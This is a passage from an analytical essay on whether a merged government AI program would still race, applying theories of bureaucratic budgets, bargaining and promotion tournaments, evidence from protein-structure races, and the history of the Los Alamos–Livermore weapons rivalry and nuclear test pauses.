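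Dunleavy's argument rests partly on who gains from a larger budget. Senior officials have the most influence over the budget, but their own pay and status may barely change when it grows. Much of the money may also pass through the agency to contractors or other public bodies, and an official who gives $5 billion to a laboratory does not get $5 billion worth of staff and offices.

Britain's Next Steps reform, which began in 1988, fits this account. Senior civil servants gave up direct control of large workforces as the government moved routine services into separate agencies. But the prime minister backed the reform, so their acceptance is only weak evidence of what they wanted.

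In a merged AI program, bureau-shaping officials might keep strategy for themselves and leave the training runs to companies. The officials would have little reason to fight for a larger program, but their contractors would. Among researchers, the same preference for interesting work could be more dangerous. A research director who would rather lead ten people on the newest model than a hundred testing the old one has a reason to want speed even if her budget doesn't grow.

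### Do officials really maximise their budgets?

McGuire (1981), in *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies*, ran the first direct tests of Niskanen's theory, using other researchers' estimates of the demand for public services. The main test concerns elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the budget per unit falls by 1%. An agency with an elasticity below one could get a larger total budget by producing less, so a budget-maximizing agency should never stay in that position. The agency in the example has an elasticity of 1.5 at 40 units.

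According to Conybeare, three of the studies in McGuire's survey reported 19 elasticities, and only six were above one. McGuire also tested the theory's predictions about agencies' demand for labour and found no support for those either. He suggested that local governments, the subject of most of the studies, may watch their agencies more closely than a national government does. A large secret program might therefore fit Niskanen's model better than a town's parks department does.

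Dolan's *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002) compared the spending preferences of the Senior Executive Service, the top ranks of the US federal administration, with those of the public. The executives wanted less spending than the public did in most broad categories, including those their own departments handled. This counts against Niskanen's theory, although an executive can favour lower spending on defence in general and still fight for more money for her own project.

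Niskanen's own test is the most relevant to a merger. He examined the budgets of federal bureaus over time and, as Conybeare reports, found that some merged bureaus received more money than they would have as separate bureaus. He took this as evidence that size brings bargaining power. But governments may merge bureaus whose work they already plan to expand, and a larger budget does not show that the merged bureau worked faster.

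### When a larger budget rewards haste

Niskanen noted in 1968 that his model was static and left out the time dimension of budget-maximizing. Applying the model to pace requires defining its units of output. If each unit is a certain amount of capability research in a year, overproduction moves the frontier faster, even if no team hurries. If the rate of progress grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, an agency that used twice as much compute as its sponsor wanted would progress about 1.4 times as fast.

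The units could also be safety tests. A budget-maximizing agency doesn't object to expensive tests if the sponsor pays for them, and it might even run too many. It opposes testing only when the delay threatens its next budget.

Suppose a team receives $50 million a month until its project ends, and hopes to win a $2 billion project afterward. Finishing a month early costs the team $50 million, so it comes out ahead only if this raises its chance of winning the new project by more than 2.5 percentage points. If the authority will choose between two teams by which finishes first, a month could easily make that much difference. The two American nuclear weapons laboratories, which competed for warhead assignments, came closer to this situation than most agencies do. If the authority has already promised the team the new project, finishing early gains it nothing, and if there is no new project,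 the team has a financial reason to take longer.

Agencies and contractors that want larger budgets can race or delay, depending on how the authority awards the next project. A threat to cancel late projects would also encourage haste, even in a program with only one team.

Budget-maximizing may also affect speed indirectly, through the equipment that officials buy. Conybeare describes an argument that officials who want to spend as much as possible now will prefer methods with high initial costs and low running costs. In AI this could mean buying more chips than the current work requires, which would let the program train larger models later. The evidence for this preference is inconclusive. One study Conybeare cites found that public universities in Virginia used less capital-intensive methods than private ones.

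### Contractors who need the next contract

Weapons companies have a more specific reason to care about timing. In *Why We Buy the Weapons We Do* (1973), the political scientist James Kurth observed that when a major American aerospace production line neared the end of one contract, the government tended to give it another, often for a similar but more advanced system. He called this the "follow-on imperative". Without new work, the company would have to dismiss skilled workers, which both the Pentagon and local members of Congress wanted to avoid.

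Lockheed's plant in Georgia, for example, built the C-141 transport plane and then the much larger C-5A. Economic theory offers some support for Kurth's explanation. Conybeare notes that cutting production is costly when equipment and staff are too specialised for other industries to use. In one of Niskanen's numerical examples, suppliers earn a surplus of 3,472 when they sell to a bureau and 1,250 when they sell to a competitive industry. He expected a bureau's suppliers to be among the strongest supporters of keeping it going.

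But the same sequence of contracts could have other causes. A company that has just built a transport plane may be the best qualified to build the next one, and Lockheed also offered the lowest price for the C-5A. The government also does not rescue every production line. Eugene Gholz showed in a 2000 article that Curtiss-Wright, one of the largest American military contractors of the Second World War, could not win the new aircraft orders it needed and left the business. Kurth's pattern is a tendency, and we cannot tell from the contracts alone how much of it came from the need to keep factories busy.

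Even if Kurth is right, his account does not imply a race. A contractor that can count on the next order does not need to beat anyone to it. It wants the new contract to start when the old one ends, so new weapons follow one another steadily, at a pace set partly by the factory's schedule.

An AI laboratory inside a merged program would similarly want to start a new training run as soon as the last one finished. Its researchers would want work and its data centres would cost money even when idle, so the laboratory would resist a pause even if no rival was close. The pressure to keep training should be weaker than the pressure to keep producing in a missile factory, because the authority could use the same chips to serve customers or run safety experiments. Researchers who joined to build the most capable models would be harder to reassign than the chips.

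### Niskanen's remedy is more competition

Niskanen would have disliked a merged program. He wrote in 1968 that reformers' passion for consolidating similar bureaus "seems diabolically designed to reduce the competition among bureaus". His first proposal was to encourage new bureaus, let existing ones take over each other's work, and have the legislature move money towards those that performed best. In his 1971 book, he also suggested using rival bureaus and private companies to fight wars more efficiently.

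Competition would help the authority discover costs. If one team claims that a model needs $3 billion and another offers to build it for $2 billion, the first can no longer make a convincing take-it-or-leave-it offer. Miller and Moe find that competition between bureaus improves the result when the oversight committee is representative, but makes no difference when the keenest supporters are firmly in charge. Conybeare cites a study of Los Angeles in which local governments that bought services from outside had lower budgets than those that used their own staff.

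A lower price for research could still mean faster research. Conybeare reports that Niskanen expected rival bureaus to become more efficient without reducing their total overproduction, a conclusion Conybeare disputes. If Niskanen was right, competing AI teams would give the authority more capability for its money, when it wanted to gain less capability each year. Moving money to the best performer would also restore the prize that a merger was supposed to remove, particularly if the authority judged performance by whose model was strongest.

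Niskanen also proposed cutting the pay of a bureau's top staff when they spent more to produce the same output. That would discourage waste without setting teams against each other, but it requires a good measure of output. If the authority counted only finished models, managers could raise their pay by skipping tests.

The authority could instead compare rival teams' costs and test results without giving more money to the team that finished first. It would get some of the information that competition provides without rewarding haste. But the teams would have a reason to cooperate against the authority. Conybeare warns that competing suppliers may collude to protect their position, and two AI teams could do so by agreeing on the same inflated estimate of the compute they need.

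## How can bargaining and careers create a race inside one organisation?

Two teams that agree to overstate how much compute they need still have to settle which of them gets the next delivery of chips. Their leaders may also want the same promotion. Budget-maximizing explains little about such rivalries. Political scientists have studied how officials under one leader bargain over decisions, and economists have studied how employees compete for jobs, favours and money.

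### How an order to slow down could become a compromise

The best-known theory of bargaining inside a government is bureaucratic politics, which holds that government decisions result from bargaining among officials with different posts and interests. Allison (1969) set it out in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a study of the 1962 crisis in which the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. The paper also considers the usual explanation, which treats a government as a single person who picks the best option, and another based on the routines that large organisations follow. Allison compared bureaucratic politics to a chess game in which several players with different aims share the pieces and negotiate every move.

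Allison developed the theory in 1972 with Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official. They expected an official's post to shape what she wants, an idea often summed up as "where you stand depends on where you sit". The officials then bargain and can end up with a policy that none of them proposed. Bargaining continues after the decision, because a leader's order usually leaves some details open and the organisation that carries it out can fill them in to suit itself.

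Suppose the authority over a merged program orders its three teams to pause frontier training for six months. One team reports that its training run is four-fifths complete and that stopping now would waste the money already spent. Another argues that its new model is a safety project, because safety researchers need a strong model to study. The defence department asks for an exemption for the third team, whose model it wants for protecting military networks. All of these objections may be sincere. The head of the program will need everyone's help next year, and she doesn't want any of them complaining to Congress. She settles for a cut that leaves each team with 60% of its compute, and promises to review it after three months.

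If progress rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, each team still moves at about 77% of its old speed, although the head wanted a halt. Her compromise may even make the teams hurry, because they know she will reconsider the allocations in three months. A team with an impressive new result by then will have a better claim to chips than one that spent the time on tests.

Bargaining can also slow development. A safety office with the power to block a training run could delay it for longer than the head intended. If a compromise spreads the chips so thinly that no team can train a larger model, progress at the frontier may stall even though every project survives. The theory gives good reason to expect that officials will change an order to slow down, but whether they weaken or strengthen it depends on who takes part and what they can block.

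### What a determined leader can do

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), Krasner objected that the theory obscures the president's power. A president chooses most of the important players, and they tend to share his views. He also decides whose advice to hear, influences agencies' budgets and can move tasks between agencies. In Krasner's view, agencies make policy on their own only on issues that don't have the president's attention.

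He found some good examples in the missile crisis. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, at first wanted a diplomatic response while the military urged force, so his post was a poor guide to his opinion. The president's brother, Robert Kennedy, was one of the most important advisers, though his job did not entitle him to a role in the crisis. After the US lost a spy plane over Cuba, the president overruled his advisers' decision to bomb a missile base.

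In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of Allison's models and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation. They thought the bureaucratic politics model neglected hierarchy, since a president can give orders to the people he bargains with, and included so many factors that it was hard to derive clear predictions from it. Allison revised his book with Philip Zelikow in 1999, but Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that the new edition fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the old conceptual problems unresolved.

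These objections are encouraging for anyone who wants a merged program to move more slowly. Its head could appoint team leaders who agreed with her about speed, dismiss those who resisted, and refuse the 60% compromise. She would therefore share responsibility if the program raced anyway.

Krasner's case is weaker on what happens after the leader decides. Kennedy ordered the Navy to pull the blockade in from 800 miles to 500, to give the Soviet leader more time to think, but Allison suggests the ships did not move as ordered. The Navy was also using the blockade to practise anti-submarine operations, and was forcing Soviet submarines to surface before Kennedy knew of any contact with Soviet ships. Krasner concedes that Kennedy had exceptional difficulty controlling events, even though he was giving the crisis almost all of his time.

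Agencies can also influence a decision through the information they provide. The Air Force had classified the missiles in Cuba as mobile, so its commander would not guarantee that a limited air strike would destroy them all. After Kennedy had chosen the blockade, civilian experts found that the missiles were not mobile. Krasner doubts that the mistake changed the decision, because Kennedy had other reasons to avoid a surprise attack. But he accepts that a president short of time may have to take the options his agencies offer. The head of an AI program would be in a similar position if a team told her that a pause would destroy months of work and she had no engineers of her own to check the claim.

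Stopping a large training run is a more realistic aim than controlling everything the teams do, because the head of the organisation can withhold the compute with one decision. Slowing the teams for several years would take many smaller decisions about what counts as frontier work and which tests are good enough. The head would have to concentrate on this for much longer than Kennedy had to concentrate on the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted less than two weeks.

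### Promotion as a prize

Team leaders who accepted the authority's pace in principle would still have their own careers to think about. In 1981 the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen described promotion as a tournament. An employer may find it hard to measure exactly how much each employee has achieved but easy to see who has achieved more, so it promotes that person. In their model, effort depends on the gap between the winner's and the loser's pay, so raising both salaries by the same amount does not make anyone work harder.

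For example, two team leaders want to run the program's next big project, and the authority will promote whoever finishes her current project first. Each week that a leader cuts from her schedule raises her chance of promotion by five percentage points. The first week costs her the equivalent of $1,000 in late nights and strained relations with her staff, the second $2,000, and so on. If the promotion is worth $100,000 to her, each week cut is worth $5,000. She cuts five weeks, because a sixth would cost her $6,000. Her rival makes the same calculation. Each still has a 50% chance of winning, but both projects finish five weeks early.

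If the promotion is worth $200,000, they both cut ten weeks. The general rule is that contestants increase their effort until

prize gap × rise in the chance of winning from one more unit of effort = cost of that unit

The left-hand side resembles the contest term in Gan's hurdle. The incentive to cut time is weaker when luck plays a larger part in the outcome. If faulty chips and unexpected bugs often decided who finished first, cutting a week might raise a leader's chances by only 2.5 percentage points, and with the $100,000 promotion she would stop after cutting two weeks.

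Team leaders hurry because the authority promotes the one who finishes first. If it promoted the leader whose model had the fewest serious faults, the same gap in pay between the promoted leader and the others would encourage testing. But anyone can see when a project finishes, whereas a fault may not appear until long after the promotion, so an authority that wants to reward care may end up rewarding speed.

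Tournaments can also discourage people from helping each other, as Lazear showed in a 1989 paper on pay equality. A team leader who finds a dangerous flaw in a training method both teams use has a reason to keep quiet if her rival's failure would get her the job. In a merged program, this could undo one of the main benefits of sharing research.

The authority has an advantage over a market here because it chooses the size of the prize. A government pay scale could keep the gap in salaries small. But the authority has much less control over the fame that comes with a breakthrough, or the offers other employers would make to the winning team's leader.

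### Competing for the boss's favour

Employees can also get ahead by persuading the boss that their project deserves more support. A manager who listens to her staff learns things she needs to know, but she also gives them a reason to spend time lobbying her instead of doing useful work. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this trade-off in 1988 and concluded that an organisation may do better if its managers sometimes refuse to listen, follow fixed rules, or make the outcome matter less to the people lobbying.

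Although lobbying takes time away from research and so might slow a program down, it pushes teams to rush when the best way to persuade the boss is to show her a more capable model. A team that must justify its compute every quarter will want something new to show each time. The authority could remove that pressure by fixing each team's share for two years, but that would make it harder to move chips to a team whose safety work turned out to be urgent.

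A company's headquarters has a similar problem when it divides capital among its divisions. Jeremy Stein argued in a 1997 paper that headquarters can create value by "winner-picking", or moving money from weaker projects to stronger ones. In 2000 he and David Scharfstein explained why this might fail. In their model, division heads can spend time improving their bargaining position, such as by making themselves attractive to other employers. The head of a weak division does more of this because she has less productive work to give up. The chief executive has to offer her something extra to stay, and he prefers to offer a larger investment budget rather than cash. Cash would come out of money he could use for his own purposes, while shareholders bear most of the cost of a bad investment. Weak divisions therefore get too much capital and strong ones too little.

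Research groups inside AI companies already compete for compute, and a merger would put more of them in one organisation. If the head of that organisation gave chips to a lagging team to stop its leader from resigning, the leading team would have fewer. The frontier might then advance more slowly, but more teams would stay close enough to it to race. If she practised winner-picking instead, fewer teams would be near the frontier, and each would have a strong incentive to look like the best one when she divided the chips. Scharfstein and Stein's theory covers how money is allocated but not how fast people work, so neither outcome follows from it directly.

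### Biologists who feared coming second

The best evidence of how much people hurry when they compete mainly for credit comes from structural biology. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Carolyn Stein, 2025) uses records from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The scientists in the sample grew a protein crystal, fired X-rays at it, and built a model of its atoms to fit the results. Most worked in universities or industry, where the first team to publish a structure gets more of the credit.

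Hill and Stein start with a model of a scientist who must decide how long to work on a project. If she spends time m on it, the value she expects is

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b]

P is the project's potential, or scientific importance, and Q(m) is the quality she reaches in time m. She gets a share a of the credit if she finishes first and a smaller share b if she finishes second. Her chance of finishing first is π, and r is the rate at which she discounts later rewards. Working longer improves the quality but lowers π. Because P multiplies everything else, importance alone gives her no reason to hurry, but important projects attract rivals, and that makes her hurry.

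They tested this on 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They counted a project as a race if two teams had worked on identical or very similar proteins and the loser deposited its structure before the winner's came out. They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure, which leaves out growing the crystal, an often slow step.

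Hill and Stein's index of quality combined the sharpness of the X-ray data, the model's fit to data set aside for checking, and the number of implausible angles in the protein's backbone. The archive calculates or checks these figures, so scientists cannot inflate them. Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential by predicting its citations from facts known in advance, such as the type of protein and how many papers had already discussed it.

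They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race than the low-potential ones, which had a rate of about 6%. Scientists finished work on the high-potential proteins about two and a half months (11%) sooner, but the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a substantial difference.

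Hill and Stein checked whether important proteins were simply harder to work on. Controlling for the proteins' size and complexity shrank the gap in quality by only about 10%. When they compared projects led by the same scientist, the more important structures were still of lower quality, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. They also compared human proteins with those of other species, which attract less competition. The extra competition for human proteins was associated with about two months' less work and a drop in quality of 0.2 standard deviations.

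Structural genomics groups are the most relevant comparison for a merged program. These publicly funded consortia aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, including ones that few other scientists were studying. They published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they had weaker reasons to be first.

| | Other laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures that appeared in a paper | 83% | 19% |
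| Structures involved in a race | 8% | 3% |
| Average time from X-ray data to deposit | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |
| Time on high-potential proteins, compared with low-potential ones | 2.5 months less | About 2 months more |
| Quality of high-potential proteins, compared with low-potential ones | 0.7 standard deviations lower | About 0.3 standard deviations lower |

The structural genomics groups did not rush their most important work. If the difference between the two kinds of laboratory is due to competition, competition shortened work on high-potential proteins by more than four months, or about 20%, and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider the quality estimate conservative. The structural genomics groups also did somewhat worse on important proteins, perhaps because they cared a little about being first or because those proteins were harder in ways the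 controls missed.

In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists how they would handle a hypothetical project, and told some of them that another team was probably working on it too. Those who expected a rival planned to take 11 months on average, compared with 17 for those who did not. The rivalry reduced an index of the checks they said they would do by only 3.4%, though scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers in ten fields found that competition shortened the planned work in every field and reduced the checks in nearly all of them.

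### How far the biology carries over to AI

Teams can evidently race without commercial rivalry, and even when the prize is fairly small. In an earlier study of the same archive, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that the winners of these races got more attention, but the losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish. The fear of losing was still enough to make scientists hurry.

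Many of the university laboratories also depended on public grants, so sharing a funder does not stop scientists from racing each other. But a body that funds hundreds of laboratories has less control over them than a merged program's authority would have over a few teams. A grant body does not usually decide who may work on a protein or when they may publish, while a merged program's authority could make both kinds of decision for its teams.

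The size of the effect is another reason for caution, because competition shortened the biologists' work by months, while Gan's common rule lengthens the takeoff period by more than four years. The study measured how scientists respond to one another, and none of them was trying to slow a whole field for safety. If career rivalry had the same proportional effect on AI teams, it would weaken a pacing policy but not cancel its effect.

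The loss of quality could matter more in AI than in biology. Biologists could redo a poor structure, and later versions recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. On average, the best version appeared 4.1 years after the first, and Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on such repeat work since 1971. An AI team could also retrain a model with ordinary faults, but it might not get a second chance after a catastrophe.

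AI research also differs from crystallography in how much extra time improves the work. Once a biologist has a good crystal, more work on the structural model usually improves it. AI teams may depend more on sudden discoveries, and a test that takes twice as long does not necessarily find twice as many dangers. Hill and Stein expect the link between haste and low quality to be weaker in fields where quality depends on unpredictable breakthroughs.

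Structural biologists once had an informal custom for preventing races. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, other teams usually let it work out the structure without competition. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. The head of a merged program could enforce a similar rule by giving each line of work to one team and forbidding the others to duplicate it. The rule would be harder to apply to general-purpose AI models than to proteins, because two teams with different assignments might still improve the same abilities.

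The structural genomics groups also show why removing a race may not slow a program down. They took longer over their most important proteins, but on average they deposited their structures more than a year sooner than other laboratories, partly because they rarely stopped to write papers. Their proteins were also smaller and simpler, so the average is hard to interpret. AI teams that stopped competing for credit might likewise test their most powerful models more carefully and still advance AI capabilities faster.

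## Did the United States control the rivalry between its two nuclear weapons laboratories?

The two laboratories that designed America's nuclear weapons, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, both belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the country's nuclear program after the Second World War. The University of California managed both under contract, so their scientists had the same employer. The laboratories still became bitter rivals. In the late 1980s a Livermore scientist joked that the Soviets were the competition but "Los Alamos is the enemy", according to *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Bartman, 2023), an article from Los Alamos.

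The rivalry between the two American weapons laboratories is the closest historical case to a merged AI program. But a merger would bring existing rivals under one authority, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission already controlled all American weapons design when it opened a second laboratory.

### How a reluctant commission got a second laboratory

Los Alamos built the first atomic bombs during World War II, and it was still the only American laboratory designing them when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, which gets much of its energy from fusing hydrogen and can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. *In any light*, by Galison and Bernstein, quotes a 1945 letter in which Teller argued that if such a weapon was possible, nobody could prevent it, only "retard its completion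 by some years". President Truman approved the work in January 1950, but Teller thought Los Alamos was too slow and campaigned for a second laboratory to compete with it.

The AEC resisted the idea of a second laboratory. The leading opponents were its chairman, Gordon Dean, and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, who now chaired the commission's scientific advisers. Teller took his campaign for the laboratory to the Defense Department and to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the members of Congress who oversaw the AEC. The Air Force endorsed the idea in late 1951.

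One of the five commissioners, Thomas Murray, was also pushing for faster work. *Notes for Chapter Fourteen*, from the archival notes to the book *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, cites Murray's diary for an October 1951 meeting at which Truman said he knew progress was slow. The scientific advisers discussed a second laboratory that December, but Oppenheimer left the discussion out of his summary of the meeting.

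In *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, Hacker (1993), the laboratory's own historian, considers the usual story, that Teller and the Air Force beat a complacent commission, partisan and incomplete. The physicist Ernest Lawrence, who ran the university's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, had already obtained an abandoned naval air station at Livermore for a giant particle accelerator that would make material for bombs. The accelerator never ran without trouble, and the AEC cancelled the program in August 1952. But Lawrence's young physicists had also used the site to prepare measurements for a Los Alamos test in 1951, and those measurements were a complete success.

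In December 1951, Murray asked Lawrence about a second laboratory near Berkeley. Lawrence suggested expanding his own laboratory at Livermore, where he already had buildings and could quickly supply staff. Dean and Oppenheimer later testified that this offer helped change their minds. In May 1952, the commissioners asked the university for help with instruments and component tests for the thermonuclear program.

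Livermore opened that September with 123 staff and a projected budget of $600,000. Its first director, Herbert York, expected it mainly to support Los Alamos. Teller certainly wanted it to compete, but Hacker finds that neither the commission nor the university cared much about writing down a mission, so the laboratory could grow into a competitor without a formal decision that it should. Later accounts tend to say instead that the government founded Livermore to provide competition.

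Livermore's first bombs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, with explosions so small that observers called them "fizzles". By then the staff had grown to well over a thousand, and the budget had doubled in a year to $14 million. An authority over AI teams could end up with an internal race in the same way, by approving a small support group that has powerful backers.

### How the second laboratory chose its projects

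Livermore and Los Alamos had essentially the same mission but approached it differently. *Warhead politics* (Francis, 1995), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines their shared history and attributes their choices to military demand, an informal rule against duplication, congressional support for competition, and Livermore's position as the "second lab".

Military demand mattered because a laboratory's designs went into service only if the armed forces wanted them. The services described the weapon they needed, and the laboratories competed to design its warhead. They held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a study by a committee of outside experts. (The NNSA, or National Nuclear Security Administration, is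 the part of the Energy Department that now oversees the laboratories.)

The rule against duplication made it harder for Livermore to win work by copying Los Alamos. Livermore's novice designers therefore tried ideas that Los Alamos had passed over or never explored. This was risky, as the fizzles showed, but their designs began to succeed in 1955.

In 1956, Teller astonished a Navy conference by promising that within five years Livermore could build a one-megaton warhead small enough for a submarine's missile. It would have to be less than a tenth the size of any existing weapon with that power. The Navy gave Livermore the job in June 1957 and received the first warheads for its new Polaris missile in July 1960. By the end of the decade, Livermore had designed most of the warheads in the country's strategic stockpile, according to *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998),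 published in the laboratory's own magazine, *Science & Technology Review*.

Giving each AI team its own line of work might therefore not prevent a race. If two teams are not allowed to build the same thing but still compete for the same customers, the newcomer has a strong reason to promise something more daring.

The rivalry did help the government find out what its laboratories were doing. In the 1980s Livermore worked on an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and Los Alamos showed that the concept was infeasible. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson told the Washington Monthly that when he wanted to hear what was wrong with a project at one laboratory, he asked people at the other. Rivals could also raise false alarms, as when Livermore reviewers wrongly concluded that a Los Alamos warhead, the W88, was unsafe and advised against building it.

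### Did Livermore race Los Alamos harder than the Soviet Union?

Francis made a much stronger claim in a 2011 interview, saying that competition between the laboratories was "as significant — or even more significant" than competition with the Soviet Union in driving innovation in the arms race (Markoff, 2011, *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race*). She said the laboratories' rivalry led Livermore to take a less conservative approach and played an essential role in developing the lighter, more powerful warheads that long-range missiles needed.

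Her claim is about innovation, and it is easier to defend than a claim about the size of the arsenal or the budget. Both laboratories faced the same Soviet threat, so the threat cannot explain why Livermore took bigger risks than Los Alamos. Her best example is Polaris, for which Teller offered the Navy far more than anyone else thought possible.

But the early history counts against her. Los Alamos built the first atomic bombs in about two years without a second laboratory. Its scientists worked fast because they feared that Germany would build one first. According to Hacker, the armed forces and politicians put little pressure on the AEC to develop a hydrogen bomb until the Soviet test of 1949. Truman then approved the hydrogen bomb, and Lawrence got his site at Livermore.

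Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the key to the hydrogen bomb's design in March 1951, eighteen months before Livermore opened. Los Alamos tested the first hydrogen bomb in 1952, before Livermore's designers had tested a weapon of their own. These dates cast doubt on the view, which the Washington Monthly attributes to historians, that the rivalry was probably worth the bad feeling because it gave America the hydrogen bomb sooner. Fear of a second laboratory may still have made Los Alamos hurry.

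Scholars more often attribute the arms race to great-power politics than to the laboratories. In *Eternal Hunger*, a student thesis, Zupo criticizes them for focusing overwhelmingly on such politics and argues that Livermore itself is driving a new arms race. The National Academies take a middle position, listing both vigorous design competitions and a strong sense of foreign threat among the key elements of Cold War weapons design, without ranking them.

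Nobody has measured the two effects separately, so "even more significant" is a judgment by someone who knows the archives well. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that the government paid for new weapons because of the Soviet rivalry, and that the rivalry between the laboratories made some of the designs more adventurous than they would otherwise have been.

Francis was exploring whether competition inside government could be a good way to promote innovation. Even the modest version of her findings should be a warning to anyone who wants a merged AI program to go slowly.

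### The pause of 1958 to 1961

Nuclear testing gave the government one very strong control over both laboratories. A test was a chokepoint, meaning an input or approval that every team needs and the principal can withhold. The laboratories depended on the government for test sites and permission, and nobody could secretly set off large nuclear explosions for long.

President Eisenhower used this control in 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating over a test ban. He halted American testing from 1 November, and the laboratories obeyed until President Kennedy restarted it in September 1961, after the Soviet Union had resumed its own tests.

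Livermore nevertheless grew throughout the pause. The table uses figures from Hacker and from Science & Technology Review, without adjusting for inflation.

| Date | Livermore's staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Opening in September 1952 | 123 | $0.6 million |
| Around the time of the failed tests | Well over 1,000 | $14 million |
| 1958, before the pause | 3,000 | $55 million |
| 1961, end of the pause | About 4,000 | $78 million |
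| 1971 | 5,300 | $129 million |
| 1988 | 8,200 | $896 million |

The laboratory kept its funding when it gave up its tests. Some of the effort went into Project Pluto, a nuclear engine for unmanned aircraft. Designers also built more elaborate computer models of explosions, partly to make up for the tests they could not carry out. There seems to have been no explicit bargain, but the growing budget would have made the loss of tests easier to accept.

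Work on Polaris continued too. The first submarine went on patrol in November 1960 with 16 armed missiles. Livermore had substantially upgraded the warhead since its last test, but the designers trusted their computer models. The pause prevented the most convincing check on the new warhead before the Navy deployed it. The Navy did not fire a Polaris missile with a live warhead until May 1962, a year and a half after the first patrol.

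An AI authority could make the same mistake by limiting whichever activity is easiest to count. For example, if it restricted large safety evaluations because they used a lot of compute, the teams could keep building models but would know less about them. Limiting training runs would work better, because a team can't produce a model without one.

The Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was a narrower restriction. It ended American tests in the atmosphere but had little effect on the design race, because the laboratories could still test underground. The United States carried out 1,032 tests between 1945 and 1992, 815 of them underground. Livermore added about another thousand staff in the decade after the pause.

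### What the laboratories received after 1992

In 1992, Congress passed a moratorium on all nuclear explosive tests, and President George H. W. Bush signed it into law. President Clinton kept the restriction and in 1996 signed a treaty banning such tests everywhere, but the Senate never ratified the treaty. The United States had not carried out another explosive test when Bartman wrote in April 2023.

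This time the effect on design was much greater. Neither laboratory took part in another full competition to design and build a new nuclear explosive. But the Soviet Union had collapsed in December 1991, and the armed forces stopped asking for fundamentally new warheads. Martz (2014), a Los Alamos weapons scientist, describes 1989 to 1992 as the most consequential period of his career and lists the Soviet collapse first among the reasons. Congress also restricted work on new designs for much of the following two decades. The test ban was therefore not the only reason the race ended. When the government stopped tests in 1958 but still wanted weapons, the laboratories continued to deliver them.

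The laboratories got a new mission, stockpile stewardship, which meant keeping the existing weapons safe and reliable without explosive tests. They inspected old warheads, replaced parts, simulated explosions and did experiments that stopped short of a nuclear chain reaction. Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry* (2005) describes the mission as a political bargain in which Democrats got an end to testing, Republicans got a commitment to a strong deterrent, and the laboratories got expensive equipment.

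The physicist Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, told Slate that the laboratories' directors struck a deal while Clinton was gathering support for the test ban treaty. Under the deal, Los Alamos got a powerful X-ray machine for photographing mock weapons as they imploded. Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, whose lasers compress tiny targets until they undergo fusion. Sandia, which was responsible for the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, got a microelectronics centre. Garwin, who liked to ask, "Will the labs stay bought?", did not think the machines were essential to stewardship.

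Livermore's managers disagreed about the lasers, and their case had some merit, because designers who cannot explode a bomb need other ways to check their calculations. Bruce Goodwin, who ran Livermore's weapons program, had estimated in 1995 that stewardship would need computers so powerful that the idea seemed "insane". Within about ten years, the laboratory had nearly finished a machine more than three times as fast as his estimate, and he admitted he had been wrong to doubt the program.

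Whether or not the new equipment was useful, it made the test ban easier for the laboratories to accept. An official who seeks the largest possible budget, as Niskanen assumes, would have little reason to fight a limit on tests if her sponsor gave her at least as much money for other work.

The ban also changed how the two laboratories treated each other. During the Cold War, they could settle many arguments with a nuclear test. After the ban, each needed the other's experts to look for mistakes in its work. By 2023, teams from the two laboratories were reviewing each other's work every year, and Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia had equal shares of Sierra, a supercomputer at Livermore. The two laboratories kept their simulation programs separate so they could compare the results.

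Mother Jones (1995) reported that no new weapon system was in formal development, but that designers were still engaged in "the sort of dreaming that costs millions".

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

Congress gave Los Alamos and Livermore another reason to compete in 2005, when it approved the Reliable Replacement Warhead program. The laboratories competed to design the first new American warhead in about two decades. The Los Angeles Times' *Rival U.S. Labs in Arms Race to Build Safer Nuclear Bomb* reported in 2006 that scientists and members of Congress had driven the program, which the Defense Department supported but had not started.

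The laboratories gave different accounts of where the idea for the new weapon came from. According to Slate, one was that it arose from problems with a Los Alamos warhead, the W76, and the other was that it came from a former Los Alamos director, who had rallied scientists around it at a conference in 2003. In either case, much of the demand for the weapon came from people who would help design it.

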